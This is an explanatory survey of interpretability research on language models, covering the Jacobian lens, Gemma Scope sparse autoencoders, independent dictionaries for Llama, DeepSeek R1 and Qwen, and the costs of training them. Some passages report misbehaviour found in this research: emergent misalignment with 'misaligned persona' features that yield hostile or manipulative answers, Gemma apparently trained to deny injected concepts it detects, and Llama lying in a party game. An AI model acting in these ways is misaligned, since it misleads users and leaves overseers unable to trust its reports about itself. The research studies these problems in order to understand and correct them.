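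Anthropic's circuit tracing requires a dictionary that is expensive to train. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which the company published in July 2026, describes a way to read some of a model's internal concepts without one. The method, called the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the activations at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer, at the same token and at later ones. It averages this over many positions and 1,000 prompts:

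$$J_{\ell} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_{\ell}$ and then applying the model's final step, which turns activations into word scores, gives a ranked list of words. These are the words the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later, across many contexts. Averaging over contexts is meant to separate concepts the model could put into words from those that only affect its next word on one prompt.

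In one example, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. It simply counted, but the list for its middle layers included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, along with "thoughts" and "consciousness". Nobody has to label these words to make them readable, which removes one source of error in attribution graphs. However, the list alone does not show what produced a concept.

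More broadly, the paper claims that these concepts form something like a global workspace. In the neuroscientific theory of that name, many specialised processes run in parallel, and information becomes available for speech and deliberate thought when it enters a space they all share. When researchers suppressed the corresponding part of a model's activations, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it did poorly at more complex internal reasoning. The paper takes no position on whether models have experiences, and notes that within a single pass a transformer has no equivalent of the brain's feedback loops.

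Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, found several close similarities to the human workspace. The two neuroscientists exchanged questions and findings with Anthropic while the company was revising its paper, so they offer an informed outside opinion but not a replication.

In its basic form, the lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the model. It also leaves out most of a model's features, because only a small part of the processing happens in the workspace.

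If a model reasons with representations of things it might output, then training what it would output should also change how it reasons. To test the theory, the researchers trained a model to produce ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved in the same situations without the interruption, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens, and ablating the corresponding representations removed most of the improvement.

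## Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2

Researchers outside Anthropic and OpenAI cannot repeat the experiments on Sonnet, GPT-4 or Haiku, because neither company releases those models' parameters. Google DeepMind, by contrast, trained dictionaries for Gemma, its family of open-weight models, and published them for anyone to download. *Gemma Scope* (2024) announced the first set, which covers the Gemma 2 models. A second set, for Gemma 3, followed in December 2025.

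### The 2024 release

Gemma 2 comes in three sizes, with roughly 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders at three places in every layer of the two smaller models: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. For the 27B model, they covered only the residual stream, at three of the 46 layers. The main release contains more than 400 autoencoders and more than 30 million features, many of which probably overlap. Most of the autoencoders come in several versions with different numbers of active features, which brings the total to over 2,000 autoencoders.

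The project used over 20 percent as much computation as training GPT-3 did. The team stored about 20 pebibytes of activations on disk because running Gemma again for every training run would have required far more computation.

Even so, the main release spreads its features over hundreds of dictionaries, while Anthropic's largest Sonnet dictionary had 34 million features for a single layer. Most of the Gemma dictionaries have between 16,000 and 131,000 features, and only a few have a million. Together, the Gemma dictionaries let a researcher follow a concept from layer to layer, which a single Sonnet dictionary does not, but rare concepts are less likely to have their own features.

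### What JumpReLU fixes

All the Gemma Scope autoencoders use JumpReLU, as does Anthropic's 2025 training procedure. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced it to separate two steps that ReLU combines, deciding whether a feature is present and measuring how strong it is.

Suppose that the encoder's raw score for a feature is 10 when the feature is present, but can be as high as 3 when it is absent. ReLU removes only negative scores, so it lets these false positives through. Subtracting 3 from every score would remove them, but would also reduce the true strength from 10 to 7. JumpReLU gives each feature a threshold $\theta$, which training adjusts:

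$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_{\theta}(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With a threshold of 3, the false positives disappear and the 10 stays at 10.

The team also replaced the L1 penalty with one that counts the active features directly:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

Here $\lVert f(x) \rVert_0$ is the number of features with a strength above zero. In the earlier example of shrinkage, a feature with a true strength of 10 came out at 7.5 when $\lambda$ was 5. Under the new penalty, that feature adds 5 at any strength above zero, so the best choice is the full 10. A feature with a true strength of 2 still disappears, because leaving it out adds 4 to the error, which is less than the penalty of 5.

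A count changes in jumps, which is why earlier teams had avoided it. On any one activation, moving the threshold slightly usually changes nothing, so training gets no signal about which way to move it. But the average loss over many activations does change smoothly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derived its slope:

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta} = \left(\mathbb{E}[I \mid z = \theta] - \lambda\right) p(\theta)$$

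$I$ is how much the feature reduces reconstruction error when its score is exactly at the threshold, and $p(\theta)$ is how often scores fall there. Training raises the threshold if that reduction is less than $\lambda$ and lowers it if the reduction is greater. The team estimates $I$ and $p(\theta)$ from the scores in a narrow window around the threshold.

On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU autoencoders reconstructed activations at least as accurately as OpenAI's TopK design with the same number of active features, and often slightly more accurately. Five people rated 405 features from JumpReLU, TopK and an older gated design, and found them about equally interpretable. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call JumpReLU a mild improvement, which seems right. JumpReLU also takes less compute to train than TopK.

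### How well the dictionaries describe Gemma

Lieberum and colleagues judged their dictionaries mainly by how much worse Gemma predicts text when rebuilt activations replace the real ones. Allowing more active features or using a larger dictionary reduces the damage. The damage was consistently greater in the residual stream than at the attention or MLP outputs, although the share of unexplained variance was similar. This makes sense because every later layer depends on the residual stream, to which a single attention or MLP output contributes only a small part.

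The team also measured error over passages of 1,024 tokens. In the 9B model's residual stream, the error rose steeply over the first few tokens and then more slowly. OpenAI's use of 64-token stretches therefore probably made its GPT-4 dictionary look better than it would on long documents.

The researchers trained most of the dictionaries on base models, which have not had the further training that turns them into chatbots. When they tested these dictionaries on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, its predictions worsened only slightly more than with dictionaries trained on the chat model itself. The base-model dictionaries did worse by a wider margin on unexplained variance. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that chat training mostly changes the weight of existing features and adds some new ones that matter little for predicting the next token. Safety researchers might care most about those new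 features, but missing them would barely affect the loss.

One result is a direct reason for caution about generalising from small models. Earlier researchers had found that transcoders did better than sparse autoencoders on the MLPs of GPT-2 small. In Gemma 2 2B, transcoders did worse with the same number of active features. Lieberum and colleagues could not tell whether this was because transcoders scale badly, because they suit Gemma's different MLP design less well, or because of a difference or mistake in training.

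The releases show less about the effect of model size than their range of models would allow. The 2024 report plots accuracy against sparsity for all three sizes, but the 27B model has only one size of dictionary. The same rise in loss also means a larger drop in ability for a stronger model, as OpenAI showed by comparing it with pretraining compute. The Gemma Scope team does report that influence on the output became more diffuse as more features were active, and that this did not seem to depend on model size. OpenAI's experiments with $k$ fixed at 32 are still better evidence of how reconstruction changes with scale.

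### What the second suite added

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extended the coverage to every layer of all five Gemma 3 models. Google DeepMind (*Gemma Scope 2*, 2025) reports that the work involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters.

| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 2: 2B, 9B, 27B | Gemma 3: 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B |
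| Layers with autoencoders | All in 2B and 9B, three in 27B | All |
| Transcoders | 2B | All five sizes, every layer |
| Multi-layer dictionaries | None | Crosscoders for all five sizes, cross-layer transcoders for 270M and 1B |
| Chat-tuned models | 9B, three layers | All five sizes |

The new transcoders include a direct route from the MLP's input to its output:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\mathrm{dec}} f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}} + W_{\mathrm{skip}}\, x$$

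Part of what an MLP does is roughly linear, and the matrix $W_{\mathrm{skip}}$ can reproduce that part without using up features. Adding the matrix improved reconstruction at every sparsity level the team plotted. The drawback is that no feature describes what passes through the matrix.

A crosscoder learns one set of features for several layers at once, here four layers spread through the model, so it can represent a concept that spans those layers as a single feature. Cross-layer transcoders, the kind Anthropic used on Haiku, exist only for the two smallest Gemma models. Each feature can write to every later layer, so doubling the number of layers roughly quadruples the parameter count. Researchers who want to trace circuits in the 27B model have to use separate transcoders for each layer. In Anthropic's tests, transcoders of this type produced the seven-step chain of Copenhagen features.

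For the chat models, McDougall and colleagues continued training the base-model dictionaries on Gemma's replies to real users' prompts, which are closer to normal use than the text used to train the Sonnet dictionaries. They also penalized features that were active too often, which eliminated all those active on more than 10 percent of tokens. Such features had tended to be hard to interpret.

The published evaluation covers less than the release does. The paper's plots of reconstruction against sparsity and of automated interpretability scores are for the 1B model, so they do not show how good the 27B dictionaries are. McDougall and colleagues also repeat the first report's caution that the field has no agreed measure of dictionary quality.

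### Why Gemma, and why again

Google DeepMind's production models belong to a different family, Gemini. Lieberum and colleagues don't directly explain why they chose Gemma, but they do remark that dictionaries trained on proprietary models are harder for other researchers to build on. A dictionary for Gemini would be of little use to researchers who couldn't see the model's activations, so Google DeepMind would also have to give them access to the model.

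Gemma Scope 2 is more surprising than the first suite, because the same team had already lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders after disappointing results on practical tasks. McDougall and colleagues say they are "less excited" about designing new kinds of autoencoder, but they are still interested in tracing circuits and debugging strange behaviour, and were encouraged by what outsiders had done with the first release. A company can consistently think its existing autoencoders are worth releasing while doubting that better ones are worth developing.

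The releases respond to the small-model critique by showing that dictionary training works throughout models of up to 27 billion parameters, more than 200 times the size of GPT-2 small. But DeepMind had already studied a larger model, Chinchilla, in 2023, and the Gemma models are much weaker than the strongest production models. Google DeepMind says the tools are essential for studying behaviour that appears only at scale. Its example is a 27B model that helped discover a potential cancer therapy, but Gemma Scope 2 has no dictionaries for that model. Better evidence comes from what other researchers have found with the tools.

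### How Gemma notices an injected concept

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, from a team that included researchers at Anthropic and MIT, used the new transcoders to explain a behaviour first seen in Claude. Researchers add a direction for a concept, such as bread, to a model's residual stream and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. The added direction makes the word "bread" more likely, which explains why the model can name it. It is harder to explain how the model notices that anything is unusual. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggested that the model might have a way to detect anomalies, but did not establish how it worked.

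*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested whether the chat version of Gemma 3 27B could detect injected concepts, using 500 concepts. The model reported an injection in about 39 percent of the trials that had one and in none of the trials that didn't. The base model could not tell the difference, and wrongly reported an injection in 42 percent of the trials without one. The ability therefore seems to come from the later stages of training. In OLMo, an open model whose developers publish versions from each stage, it appeared only after training that contrasts preferred answers with rejected ones.

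Replacing the output of the MLP in layer 45 with its average from runs without an injection reduced detection of injected concepts from 39 to 24 percent, the largest drop for any layer. The researchers then used the transcoders to find 200 features that pushed the model most strongly towards answering "No". These "gate" features are active by default and weaken when the researchers inject a concept. Resetting them to their normal strengths while leaving the injected concept in place reduced detection from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. Copying their weakened strengths into runs without an injection made the model report an injected concept up to 25 percent of the time.

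The team also reset the 200 features that most promoted "Yes", but this made no meaningful difference. That counts against the explanation that injecting a concept just makes the model more agreeable.

The other half of the circuit is less fully explained. It consists of features in earlier layers that respond to the injected concept and suppress the gates. Some are specific, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to granite, but there are hundreds of thousands of candidates, and removing the highest-ranked ones has only a modest effect on detection. The researchers can describe what these features do collectively, but they can't reduce them to a short list.

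This is still a good answer to the criticism about toy tasks. Researchers had guessed that anomaly detection might be involved, but nobody could have specified this mechanism in advance. It also resembles a mechanism in Haiku, which declines to answer by default unless features that respond to a familiar name override that default. Finding the same kind of mechanism in models from two companies modestly supports universality.

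The study needed the model as well as the dictionaries, because the team compared Gemma's base and chat versions and made a third version by removing a direction that causes refusals. At a lower injection strength, removing that direction raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and false alarms from zero to 7.3 percent. Chat training apparently gives Gemma the ability to detect injections and also teaches it to deny them.

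### The search for reasoning features

Many researchers have looked for features that represent reasoning by comparing worked solutions with ordinary text and picking the features that differ most between them. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether features found this way do represent reasoning. Their main experiments used Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries for the 4B and 12B chat models. They repeated the procedure on other open models, covering 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset in total.

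For each combination, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text, then inserted a few of the words that most strongly activate each feature into the ordinary text. A feature that responds to reasoning should change little when a stray "wait" or "therefore" is added. But between 45 and 90 percent of the features became significantly more active.

Ma and colleagues examined 248 of the features that had passed this test. They used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to hypothesize what activated each feature and to write counterexamples. Some were non-reasoning text that activated the feature, and others were rewordings of real reasoning that did not activate it. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or to the formal tone of a textbook.

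The researchers offer a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose a passage of reasoning always contains one simple cue and a meaning that can take many forms. A dictionary can represent the cue with one feature, but it needs many weak features to represent the meaning, and each one incurs the sparsity penalty. In their simplified model, the amount of the meaning that survives shrinks exponentially as its number of dimensions grows. A dictionary could therefore keep the cue and lose the reasoning even if its directions were perfect.

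The 12B model did somewhat better than the 4B model on the first test, which used inserted words. In five of six comparisons at the same layer number and on the same data, more of its features passed. However, the same layer number falls at a different relative depth in each model, and none of the features the team examined further passed the second test in either model.

The test was strict: a language model had ten rounds to find counterexamples, and many features that researchers regard as well understood might also fail it. Ma and colleagues used dictionaries of only 16,384 features for Gemma 3 and cut their texts into pieces of 64 tokens, which is short for a chain of reasoning. They point out that reasoning may be spread across many features. Their results still undermine the common practice of naming a single feature after the kind of text that activates it.

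Features from the 27B model give another reason to be cautious about feature labels. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave more widely. Amplifying a feature labelled as a generator of sarcastic asides produced a misalignment rate of 11.25 percent. The rate was 8.75 percent both for a feature labelled as a detector of requests for advice about infidelity and for one labelled as relating to taboo subjects, which someone choosing features by label would probably have tried first.

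## Dictionaries trained by independent groups on large open-weight models

Gemma Scope 2 covers models of up to 27 billion parameters. Groups outside Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have trained dictionaries for much larger open-weight models, including one with a trillion parameters. Their results help show whether the labs' findings hold in other models. But these groups have less money than the labs, and most have had to choose between covering one layer of a very large model and every layer of a smaller one.

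### One layer or all of them

Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, has worked on the largest models. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (McGrath, Balsam and colleagues, 2024) describes Goodfire's sparse autoencoder for a Meta model with 70 billion parameters. The company's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* presents two more for DeepSeek R1, a 671-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes work on Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters. In each case the company studied a single layer.

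Other groups chose smaller models and covered more of each one. *Llama Scope* (2024), from Fudan University in Shanghai, is a set of 256 autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, covering four places in each of its 32 layers at two dictionary sizes. The non-profit research group EleutherAI trained dictionaries for the same model on about 8.5 billion tokens and published them as *sae-llama-3.1-8b-64x*. Even with an 8-billion-parameter model, a group may not finish training every dictionary. In EleutherAI's earlier release for Llama 3 8B, *sae-llama-3-8b-32x-v2*, only the dictionary for layer 24 had finished training, and the rest were early checkpoints.

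*Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) provides dictionaries for every layer of seven models with up to 35 billion parameters. The team works for Alibaba and made the models itself, so it is outside the three labs but has the same inside access to its models as they have to theirs. It trained the dictionaries on private pretraining data. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used public text to train dictionaries for chat versions of Qwen3 with up to 8 billion parameters, which makes the training easier to repeat.

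*Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) is also only partly independent. Members of Anthropic's fellowship programme did the work and an Anthropic researcher supervised it, but the models and dictionaries are public.

| Source | Model | Layers | Features per dictionary | Training data | Evaluation | Available to download |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGrath and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | Layer 50 of 80 | Not stated | Conversations with chatbots | Steering, scored by Claude | Dictionary, without its toxic features |
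| Goodfire | DeepSeek R1, 671B | Layer 37 | Not stated | Reasoning and mathematics | Steering examples | Two dictionaries and example texts |
| Goodfire | Kimi K2 Thinking, 1 trillion | One | Not stated | 3 billion tokens | Steering examples | No dictionary listed |
| *Llama Scope* | Llama 3.1 8B | All 32 | About 32,000 and 128,000 | Public web text and books | Reconstruction | 256 dictionaries |
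| EleutherAI | Llama 3.1 8B | Several places, including layer 23 | 64 times the model's width | 8.5 billion tokens | None on the release page | Dictionaries with adjustable sparsity |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Seven Qwen models, 1.7B to 35B | All | About 32,000 to 128,000 | Private pretraining data | Classification, steering, further training | 14 groups of dictionaries |
| *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* | Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B | Several | 131,072 | 500 million tokens | Steering and ablation | Dictionaries and code |

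Researchers have also trained dictionaries for gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's smaller open-weight model. Andy Arditi released a set of dictionaries in September 2025 with about 131,000 features each, which anyone can browse on Neuronpedia (*gpt-oss-20b*, 2025).

The evaluation column shows a weakness in the work on the largest models. Goodfire reports that its Llama 3.3 dictionary has about 121 active features per token, but not how much of the activations it leaves unexplained. Published weights let others measure this. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ran 44 released autoencoders, including some from Gemma Scope and *Llama Scope*, on the same Wikipedia articles. *Qwen-Scope* was harder to treat consistently because its team had filtered out unusually large activations without specifying the threshold.

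### Llama 3.3 70B

Goodfire trained its 70B dictionary on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with chatbots, starting from the settings Anthropic published in April 2024. These conversations are closer to ordinary use than the training text for the Sonnet and GPT-4 dictionaries. The features included groups for biomedical knowledge, programming, physics and the sounds of words. Other features made fine distinctions between kinds of behaviour, but McGrath and colleagues had not checked whether those features had distinct effects.

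In one demonstration, they asked the model about the Andromeda Galaxy while turning up a feature for talking like a pirate. Another model, Claude, scored the answers from 0 to 100 for coherence and pirate style. A little pirate speech appeared at a strength of 0.4, and at about 0.5 the style changed completely. At 0.6, most of the facts were still right, apart from the galaxy's size. At 1, many facts were wrong, and the model had converted some of them to nautical units such as knots. At 1.4, every factual claim was false, but the answer still received a high score.

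Goodfire had not asked Claude to check the facts, which explains the high score. But according to *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, Goodfire used a similar procedure to judge how well its dictionaries steered models in general. A dictionary could do well on such a test while badly damaging the model's accuracy.

McGrath and colleagues also found that narrower dictionaries with fewer active features worked better for steering, though wider ones would probably be better for classification. The best dictionary therefore depends on the task, which complicates comparisons with the labs' much wider dictionaries.

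A separate group has since used Goodfire's dictionary for a more careful study. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday and technical subjects while amplifying an unrelated feature. In one case, they asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate probability while amplifying a feature for body positions. The model began to write about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly relevant answer.

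The 70B model restarted and improved its answer in 3.8 percent of about 4,900 trials. The rate was below 1 percent in Llama 3.1 8B and in three Gemma 2 models. Without steering, none of the models restarted in 7,892 trials. McKenzie and colleagues could not tell whether the 70B model's size, design or training explained its higher rate. A small model might also recover without an explicit statement in its output, which their measure would miss.

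The researchers identified 26 features that might be involved in the restarts by comparing activity on answers that matched their questions with activity on shuffled answers. Setting all 26 to zero reduced the share of responses with a restart from 7.4 to 5.5 percent, while ablating random features did not reduce it. The 26 features therefore contribute to the behaviour, but most restarts happened without them.

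The restart seems to depend largely on the text the model has already written. An unsteered model given an answer that began off topic corrected itself 7 to 13.5 percent of the time, compared with 2 to 3 percent for a steered model given the same kind of opening. The unsteered model had no altered activations to detect, so detecting them isn't necessary for a restart. After the restart, the relevant text the model had just written accounted for only about half of its success in staying on topic while the steering continued.

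Goodfire trained the dictionary on layer 50, but McKenzie and colleagues got better results by adding its directions at layer 33. They first called the 26 features "off-topic detectors" but dropped the name because about half were more active on relevant text. They considered the dictionary's automatic labels unreliable. Wrong labels may also explain why DeLeeuw and colleagues could not stop the 70B model from lying in their party game, even with a feature labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods".

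Goodfire removed about 3.5 percent of the 70B dictionary's features before releasing it, because they were harmful or dead. McGrath and colleagues said most of the harmful ones concerned graphic descriptions of crime, so their absence probably doesn't explain the party game result. A researcher would have to ask Goodfire for the full version to rule that out. McKenzie and colleagues found their 26 features with a search tool in Goodfire's online service. The company has since retired the service, according to its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. The dictionary is still available, but anyone repeating the search would need to write a replacement for the tool.

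### DeepSeek R1

Goodfire trained one R1 dictionary on its own reasoning dataset, which it also published, and the other on a public collection of mathematical reasoning. Some of the dictionaries' features correspond to behaviour typical of reasoning models, such as backtracking, in which the model abandons one approach and tries another.

Steering R1 did not work from the first token of its reasoning, only after the model had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about". More than 95 percent of R1's English reasoning begins with "Okay,". Goodfire's explanation is that the opening phrase was so common in training that R1 treats it as part of the prompt. As support, the company found unusually strong activations near the end of the phrase, similar to those other models show at the start of a response.

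Goodfire steered R1 with a division feature on the question "What is 1024 times 2?" and with a feature for answering quickly on a question about the meaning of life. Each feature changed R1's behaviour only within a limited range of strengths. Unexpectedly, steering some features beyond that range made R1 return to its normal behaviour, and it became incoherent only at still higher strengths. Claude 3 Sonnet's output, by contrast, had degenerated when Templeton and colleagues steered its features too strongly.

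Goodfire suggests that training on long reasoning teaches a model to recognise when it is confused and correct itself. Llama 3.3 70B is not a reasoning model but also recovered, which makes it less likely that such recovery is specific to reasoning models. The two effects may be different, however. Llama's recoveries were most common at moderate steering strengths and became rarer as steering increased. Goodfire had not studied R1's behaviour systematically, and its examples do not show how often either effect occurs.

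Studies of smaller reasoning models provide some causal evidence. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) trained transcoders to describe how fine-tuning for reasoning had changed a model's MLPs. Suppressing features connected with hesitation made the model's answers shorter and only slightly less accurate. This shows that the features affect how long the model deliberates, but not that they carry out the reasoning. Ma and colleagues' failure to find any genuine reasoning features is a good reason not to assume that they do.

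Few outsiders can repeat the R1 experiments because the model is so large, so Goodfire published databases of the texts that activate each feature most strongly. People can use these to examine the features without running R1. According to the download page, *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37*, Goodfire first uploaded the wrong version of one dictionary and later replaced it.

### What a 70-billion-parameter model would cost

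A rough calculation shows why independent groups cover so little of a large model. Suppose that a group wants residual-stream dictionaries for Llama 3.3 70B, trained on a billion tokens. The model has 80 layers, and its residual stream has 8,192 dimensions. At two bytes per number, storing the activations of one layer takes

$$10^9 \times 8{,}192 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 16 \text{ terabytes}$$

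and storing all 80 layers takes about 1,300 terabytes.

Running the model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. If an H100 chip manages 400 trillion operations per second, about 40 percent of its maximum, a billion tokens require

$$\frac{2 \times (70 \times 10^9) \times 10^9}{4 \times 10^{14}} \approx 350{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 97 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

An autoencoder with $n$ features has about $2 \times 8{,}192 \times n$ parameters, and training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. The same chip speed gives these totals:

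| Coverage | Storage | GPU-hours to run the model once | GPU-hours to train the dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, 65,536 features | 16 TB | 97 | 4.5 |
| One layer, 1 million features | 16 TB | 97 | 72 |
| One layer, 34 million features | 16 TB | 97 | 2,300 |
| All 80 layers, 65,536 features each | 1,300 TB | 97 | 360 |
| All 80 layers, 1 million features each | 1,300 TB | 97 | 5,700 |

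These figures are optimistic. Goodfire's run on Kimi K2 Thinking processed 3 billion tokens in six hours on ten machines with eight GPUs each. That is 160 GPU-hours per billion tokens, even after considerable engineering to speed it up. The activations for one layer took up about 33 terabytes even after compression. Kimi also uses only part of its network on each token, whereas Llama uses all of it.

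Even so, a billion tokens is affordable for one layer, since running the model costs about $300 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour. Covering every layer is harder, mainly because storing the activations would cost about $26,000 a month at an assumed $20 per terabyte. A group can avoid storing them by recomputing them as it trains, as EleutherAI's software does, but it must then run the model again each time it changes the training settings.

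Rare concepts are a bigger obstacle. If the frequency rule found in Claude 3 Sonnet holds, a dictionary with 65,536 live features would probably miss concepts that occur much less than once in 65,000 tokens. Larger dictionaries also need more text. Training million-feature dictionaries for all 80 layers on 40 billion tokens, the amount OpenAI used for its GPT-4 dictionary, would take about 229,000 GPU-hours and cost nearly $700,000, not counting failed runs. A 34-million-feature dictionary for one layer would have about 557 billion parameters, eight times as many as the model itself.

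Projects have made these compromises in different ways. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) covered every layer of Llama 3.1 70B, but with only 8,192 features per layer, as many as the residual stream has dimensions. If the superposition hypothesis is right, that is too few to separate most of the model's features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* used 32,768 features for one layer of the same model but trained on only 5 million tokens. On models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, *DLM-Scope* (2026) was able to train 36 autoencoders per model, each on 150 million tokens.

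In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) trained autoencoders on Llama 3.1 8B with a fixed number of training tokens, but varied what share of them were new rather than repeated. Beyond a certain point, repeating stored activations worked almost as well as collecting new ones. In most runs, this reduced storage by a factor of 8 to 64.

The saving shrinks as dictionaries grow. With 1.28 billion training tokens, a dictionary of about 16,000 features needed 20 to 40 million different activations, while one with 128,000 features needed 160 to 320 million. If the trend continued, a dictionary of a million features would need more than a billion, so a run of 1.28 billion tokens would save almost nothing.

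Repetition also cannot supply a concept that is missing from the stored text. If a concept appears with probability $p$ at each token, the chance that a store of $U$ tokens contains no example of it is

$$(1-p)^U$$

assuming that tokens are independent. For a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens, a store of 160 million tokens has about an 85 percent chance of missing it entirely. The average reconstruction error would hardly register the loss. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise warns that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well before its individual features become reproducible.

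### How the results compare with the labs'

The independent work supports several of the labs' findings. OpenAI had found that larger models are harder to reconstruct with a dictionary of a given size. Koriagin and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 32,000 features, with 32 active at a time, on three sizes of Qwen3. The best dictionary for the 1.7B model explained 79.6 percent of the variance, and the best for the 8B model explained 74.3 percent. *Qwen-Scope* used OpenAI's extra loss term and had almost no dead features. This supports the view that dead features are an engineering problem, though its dictionaries were much smaller than the labs' largest.

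The Qwen Team's findings about features that work across languages also agree with earlier work. The team looked for features that were active more often on toxic text than on harmless text in 13 languages. Languages shared the most features in the middle layers, and the 8B model showed somewhat more sharing than the 1.7B model. Lindsey and colleagues had found the same pattern when they compared Claude 3.5 Haiku with a smaller model. Toxic features that the Qwen Team found using English text could also identify toxic text in many of the other languages, although less closely related languages shared fewer features.

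The clearest attempt to reproduce a lab's result concerns emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reported that "misaligned persona" features, including one for a toxic persona, help explain the effect in GPT-4o. The Anthropic fellows trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on bad medical advice, then looked for the features whose directions best matched the resulting change in activations. They found features for evil characters, manipulation and sarcasm, some of which resembled OpenAI's.

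Amplifying these features produced hostile answers. Ablating ten of them at a single layer considerably reduced the rate of misaligned responses in each model, but not to zero. The fellows had selected the ten by hand from the 200 best-matching features. Unexpectedly, the features also became more active in models trained on good medical advice, though the increase was smaller. The fellows' dictionaries had about one-sixteenth as many features as OpenAI's and were trained on one two-hundredth as many tokens. A group with modest resources can therefore recover part of a lab's explanation, at least when it has a good idea of what to look for.

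The Qwen Team, a developer outside the labs, has also found their methods useful. When a Qwen model answered an English question partly in Chinese, the team found a strongly active feature for Chinese and suppressed it, which removed the Chinese text. The team then penalised such features in training to make the problem less common. It also amplified features for repetition to produce examples of endless repetition, which it used to train models to avoid it.

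Outsiders can do similar experiments by fine-tuning an open-weight model, but they cannot follow the training of a closed one. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind can check whether the features found in Llama or R1 also appear in their current production models, when those features develop during training, and whether they become active when the models misbehave with real users. The labs could also settle how much a dictionary with tens of millions of features reveals about a very large model that a dictionary with 65,000 would miss. Outsiders could study this in principle, but they can rarely afford to.

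## How the published examples were chosen

Goodfire illustrated its DeepSeek R1 dictionary with a few steering examples, and the larger labs also present much of their evidence through individual cases. A team with millions of features can find a striking example even if most of the features make no sense. In 2022, Räuker and colleagues complained that interpretability papers showcased successes without showing how often the methods failed. To judge whether the large-model projects did better, a reader needs to know how each team picked its examples and how many others it tried.

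### Existence proofs and base rates

Lindsey and colleagues call their Haiku case studies "existence proofs", meaning concrete evidence that a mechanism operates in a certain context. One good case is enough for that, but estimating a base rate, the share of all cases in which something holds, requires counting the failures too.

In one Haiku case study, the researchers described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe abdominal pain, a mild headache and nausea, and asked which other symptom to check for. Haiku suggested visual disturbances, a sign of pre-eclampsia. When they suppressed the features for that diagnosis, Haiku suggested decreased appetite, which fits a problem with the bile ducts. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), a philosophy paper, argues that the graph from a case study like this can justify only "local" trust, for this type of diagnosis in this type of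 case. A hospital would also want to know how often Haiku reasons this way about other patients.

Selective publication does little to weaken an existence proof if the test was hard to pass by luck. Replacing Haiku's Texas features with California ones made it answer "Sacramento", and a team could try a thousand wrong explanations without getting such a specific result by accident. Selection does more damage when the test is easier. If a wrong explanation has a 5 percent chance of passing a check, a team that checks 200 of them should expect about ten to pass, and a reader who sees only those ten cannot tell that anything is wrong.

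*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of that field, warns that many interpretability findings rest on small sets of examples. It suggests that statisticians develop corrections for researchers who screen thousands of neurons. Such corrections demand stronger evidence for each result as the number of tests grows, so they require a record of every test.

### Random samples from Claude 3 Sonnet

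Templeton and colleagues began with four Sonnet features, for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure. They chose features with straightforward meanings because automated scoring was more reliable for them, and they stated that the four were not representative. Claude 3 Opus rated about 1,000 activations of each feature on a scale from 0 (text unrelated to the feature's description) to 3 (text that matched it cleanly).

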